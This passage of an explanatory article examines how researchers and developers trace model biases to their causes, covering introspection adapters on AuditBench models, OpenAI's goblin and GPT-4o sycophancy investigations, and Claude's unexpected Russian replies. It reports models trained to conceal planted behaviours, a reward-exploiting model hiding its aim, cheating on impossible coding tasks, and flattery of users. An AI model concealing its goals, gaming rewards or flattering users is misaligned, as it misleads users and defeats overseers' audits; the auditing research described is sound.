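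The models already seem to contain much of the necessary information. In tests on Qwen3 14B, adding one constant vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. A minimal adapter in one layer did 68.9% as well as the full one. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out a latent ability, but they don't claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense. Unlike Atkinson and colleagues, who studied decision weights, they did not check whether the reports share internal causes with the behaviour.

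### Sixteen biases but not the aim behind them

Shenoy and colleagues also asked the rebuilt reward-exploiting model 100 general questions. It reported 2 of its 52 biases without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that its training had never directly rewarded. It never reported trying to please reward models.

A developer with this list could test for those 16 biases and train them away, but the model would still have the other 36. It would also still have the aim, which had already led it to exploit biases that were only described in documents. A developer who knew the aim would know to look at the reward and at the documents about reward models. Similarly, a hiring model might accurately list its biases against employment gaps, short jobs and unfamiliar universities but omit that it learned all three by imitating one strict recruiter, so the list would not identify the data that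 caused them.

The adapter may have missed the model's aim for at least two reasons. It learned from copies that mostly had one behaviour each, and from descriptions of what they did, so nothing in its training rewarded finding a common cause. The model's concealment training had also discouraged any mention of flaws in reward models. Attaching the adapter to the version from before that stage, which named the cause readily, would help to separate these explanations. *WaXup* (2026), a follow-up, merges models with different behaviours and trains the adapter to describe both. That may produce longer lists, but describing two behaviours does not explain why a model has them.

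An investigator can get a similar list without any self-report. Kocher and colleagues run the fine-tuned model and its base model on ordinary web text and compare the scores they give to each possible next token *v*:

Δ(*v*) = score from fine-tuned model − score from base model

They then count which tokens most often show the largest increases. In a model with planted biases, these tokens were related to roughly a third of the biases, similar to the adapter's 16 of 52. The measures aren't equivalent, since a related word is a weaker clue than an explicit description. But comparing the two models requires only their outputs, not an adapter trained on hundreds of copies.

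### Are planted biases easier to find than natural ones?

A planted bias usually comes from a few thousand examples on one subject. A natural one may come from many texts mixed in with everything else a model learns, and may leave a much fainter trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives good evidence for this worry. The researchers compared 33 models with planted behaviours or beliefs to the original models, averaging the difference in activations over the first few tokens of random web text. Adding this difference to the activations made the models write text resembling their fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained to express a love of cats began to write about "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

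An AI agent that could see these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. But the method used by Kocher and colleagues could still find relevant words when the training contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

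Planted biases can also be harder to find than natural ones. Every model in AuditBench was trained to deny its planted behaviour, but a model that naturally prefers formally worded loan applications has probably had no such training. The agent's success also depended heavily on how researchers planted and hid the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% on those trained on conversations with the stronger kind. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which version best resembles a future commercial model.

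Some planted behaviours may barely be present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3 14B. Only 7 passed. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, the cause may be a poorly planted behaviour rather than a poor method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should also check whether planting a behaviour has damaged the model's general abilities or made its activations unnatural. It lists the paper on the 2025 game as reporting only how often the planted behaviour occurred.

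Shenoy and colleagues tested part of the objection. Their adapter normally learns to describe how a copy differs from M, so it might fail to report anything M already did. They started from an AuditBench model, fine-tuned copies of it with other behaviours, and trained an adapter to report only those behaviours. Then they attached the adapter to the starting model. They did this for two behaviours, praising Anthropic staff and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

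The adapter reported the existing behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviours were added after the adapter was trained. Without an adapter, neither model ever reported its behaviour. The adapter therefore does not depend entirely on a behaviour being new, but it succeeds less than half as often on behaviours that were there before its training.

This answers only part of the objection, because the existing behaviours were also planted, by fine-tuning on demonstrations, and may have left the same kind of trace as any other narrow training. The test also covered only two behaviours. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to a real base model, the original Llama, many of the behaviours it reported were made up, drawn from the adapter's training examples. A correct report that appears in 8% of responses is useful to researchers who know what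 they planted, but an auditor would have to pick it out from the false ones.

The activation-reading tools that had helped with planted quirks gave no benefit on natural behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE tests, which is further reason for caution. A fairer trial of the adapter would use natural biases that paired tests have already measured, such as the preference for formal wording in Gemma's loan decisions. Researchers could train an adapter for Gemma and compare how often it reported that preference with how often it reported preferences that Gemma doesn't have.

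## Developers' investigations of released models

Developers who notice a natural bias in their own model can look for its source in material that outsiders rarely see, such as rewards, training data and earlier versions of the model. They seldom publish what they find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed exception, perhaps because the bias was harmless. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

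### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked for creature words to be included. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but did not consider the increases especially alarming.

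Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a standing instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average,

66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 27

times as many mentions as the average ChatGPT response. That average includes the Nerdy responses themselves. The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, or about 0.34 times the average, so the rate in Nerdy responses was about 78 times the rate in all the others. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

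OpenAI then suspected the training for this personality. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the instruction, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

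Reusing outputs could have made this worse. Developers often use text that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a habit that was rewarded once can be trained into the next model. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

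### How strong the evidence is at each step

The rise after GPT-5.1, the concentration in Nerdy responses, and the parallel rise with and without the instruction are all correlations. We would expect the parallel rise if the habit had spread, but any other training change that made the model generally more whimsical could also have produced it.

The comparison of rewards is better evidence because it holds the task fixed. But an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may have raised the reward. A counterfactual test would replace "goblin" with a duller word in the same output and score it again. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

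OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often, which is good evidence that the personality's instruction had been triggering many of the mentions. But this tested the effect of the instruction, not the effect of the reward, which had already shaped the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. If a model trained after both changes doesn't mention goblins, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible. A cleaner experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one of them without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often they mention goblins when the instruction is absent.

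The role of the reused outputs is the least certain part. Finding goblins in the fine-tuning data shows that the feedback loop was possible, but not how much it contributed. Rosser and Lee, for example, removed bold type from their model's fine-tuning data, but the model kept using it.

OpenAI identified a cue, a training stage and a reward, which is more than most investigations manage, but critics have also pointed out that it doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. The part of the Nerdy instruction that OpenAI published asks for playful language and doesn't mention creatures. One guess is that a language model assigned the reward and associated nerdiness with fantasy games. If so, investigators would have to look for the source of the bias in that model's training data.

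### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, so the fixes came too late. Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing the model in Codex.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's remedy was to give the model another instruction, which was never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction and have the model mention goblins again.

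Such an instruction does not change the model's weights. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review of research and user reports, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that lists of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgements. With goblins, the wording was the only problem. But if an employer told a hiring model never to mention employment gaps, the model might still give lower scores to applicants who had them, and the bias would be harder to notice.

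### How OpenAI explained GPT-4o's flattery

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious bias, with less certain results. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release and published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) within the following week.

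The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary reward itself. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If only the primary reward counts, training favours the frank answer. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the scores become

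frank: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

and training now slightly favours flattery.

OpenAI called this an "early assessment". It said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. In its account, OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison of rewards like the one for goblins.

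Withdrawing the update reversed all its changes at once, so it could show that the update caused the problem but not which part of it did. To separate the effects of just three changes, including any effects that appear only when changes are combined, OpenAI would have to train 2³ = 8 versions of the model, one for each combination.

Wu and colleagues cite independent evidence from Sharma and colleagues, who found that people and preference models often rate a response higher when it matches the user's stated view. This finding makes the thumbs-up reward a plausible cause, but doesn't establish how much the reward contributed to this update.

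OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the problem. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, their approval can't show that a model has become too flattering.

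### English messages with Russian replies

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic traced another odd habit to faulty training data. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its training and testing, describes early versions that sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages. When a user who couldn't sleep wrote in English about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, the model replied in Russian.

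Tools for reading the model's activations picked up signs of Russian at the word "next", before "vodka" appeared. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka", the apparent cue, to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the activations represented the language of the reply long before the model used it.

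The researchers suspected faulty examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. If someone had translated users' messages into English but left the replies in the original language, a model trained on these pairs would learn to look for subtle signs of the user's first language, because those signs predict the language of the reply. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

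This is a good piece of tracing because the hypothesis predicted something specific that the researchers then found. Training a version of the model without those examples would test the hypothesis more directly. The activation-reading tools helped the researchers identify a possible cause, although Karvonen and colleagues' tests suggest that models can often guess such causes without them. Confirming the hypothesis required access to the training data.

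### Counting words and measuring judgements

Anyone can search for "goblin" in a collection of responses. Even then, someone has to decide which uses count as a problem, as OpenAI found with the frogs. Wu and colleagues propose two separate measures for a verbal tic:

*I* = responses containing the pattern / all responses

*U* = responses containing an unwarranted use of the pattern / all responses

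If "frog" appeared in 40 of 10,000 responses and was out of place in 3 of them, *I* would be 0.40% and *U* would be 0.03%. Software can calculate *I*, but calculating *U* requires judging whether the word was out of place in each of the 40 responses.

Measuring sycophancy depends mostly on judgement, because agreeing with a user is sycophantic only if the user is wrong or the praise is undeserved. Counting phrases such as "great question" therefore doesn't measure it. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and scores it from 1 to 10 in automated tests. According to Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, in about 4,000 test conversations each. These scores compare how sycophantic the models are on those tests, but don't measure the percentage of ordinary answers that are sycophantic.

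Measuring political bias also requires a definition of neutrality. Anthropic noticed that some Claude models' answers to controversial political questions were closer to a government's official position when the questions were asked in the local language than in English. To measure this, it asked the same questions in both languages and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each answer from 1 (opposed to the government) through 5 (balanced) to 10 (in full agreement). The gap between languages was large for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and much smaller for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Comparing languages avoids some disputes about what a balanced answer is, since a grader that is equally biased in both languages would still detect a gap.

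Anthropic credits the improvement to training that targeted consistency across languages. A developer can evidently reduce a bias this way without finding the data that caused it, but the same data could cause the bias again in the next model.

Broader differences in judgement are harder still to trace. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 anonymised conversations to see which values its models express. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Arabic and Hindi, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic presents the analysis as a first step towards asking why values shift, with training and cultural context as possible influences. OpenAI's goblin investigation could start from a single word, whereas Anthropic's researchers had to construct the scales they used to compare values.

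### What outsiders can do without the records

The investigations by OpenAI and Anthropic relied on several kinds of record:

| Question | What the developer used | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the habit grow? | Usage statistics | Count words in their own samples |
| Where was it concentrated? | Usage statistics for each personality | Test each personality while it is available |
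| Did a reward favour it? | Rewards for individual training outputs | Guess from published descriptions |
| Did it spread during training? | Outputs from different points in training | Compare released versions |
| Was it in the training data? | The fine-tuning data | Search the data, if the developer publishes it |

Comparing released versions can be difficult because a developer may change a model without changing its name. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version that repeated itself less, but kept the same name. Wu and colleagues note that Xiaomi announced the change, but an outsider who missed the announcement could have mistaken the two models for one.

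Some researchers have tried to do training data attribution without access to the model itself. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained a substitute, or proxy, on the same data as the target model and calculated each example's influence on the proxy instead. To check the results, they retrained the target on 50 random subsets *S*ⱼ of the data. For each test example *z*, the score is

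rank correlation between *f*ⱼ(*z*) and Σ *τ*ᵢ, over the 50 subsets

where *f*ⱼ(*z*) is the output of the model trained on *S*ⱼ, and Σ *τ*ᵢ adds up the estimated influence of all the examples in that subset. A score of 1 means that the estimates put the 50 models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they are no help.

When the target was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a proxy of identical design scored 0.169, one with two thirds as many weights scored 0.165, and one with only 3% as many scored 0.104. The proxy's design mattered more than its size. When the target was an image classifier, an identical proxy scored 0.324 and one from the same family with a quarter of the weights scored 0.284, but a larger network of a somewhat different design scored only 0.099. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, so being able to query a model doesn't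 make up for not knowing how it is built.

Even the best of these scores are modest, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has all the training data. They argue that attribution makes little sense otherwise, since there would be no examples to score. They hope that transparency laws will help, but the EU's AI Act requires only a summary of the training data from developers. A summary might mention conversations written by earlier models without revealing that many of those conversations mention goblins. The method also assigns influence to training examples, so it would not by itself reveal a faulty reward.

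A proxy could be more useful to a company that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own records. An employer that fine-tuned a model on past hiring decisions would have that data, even if the developer kept everything else secret. The employer could use a proxy to find the records most likely to have made the model penalize employment gaps, then fine-tune the commercial model again without them and see whether the penalty shrinks.
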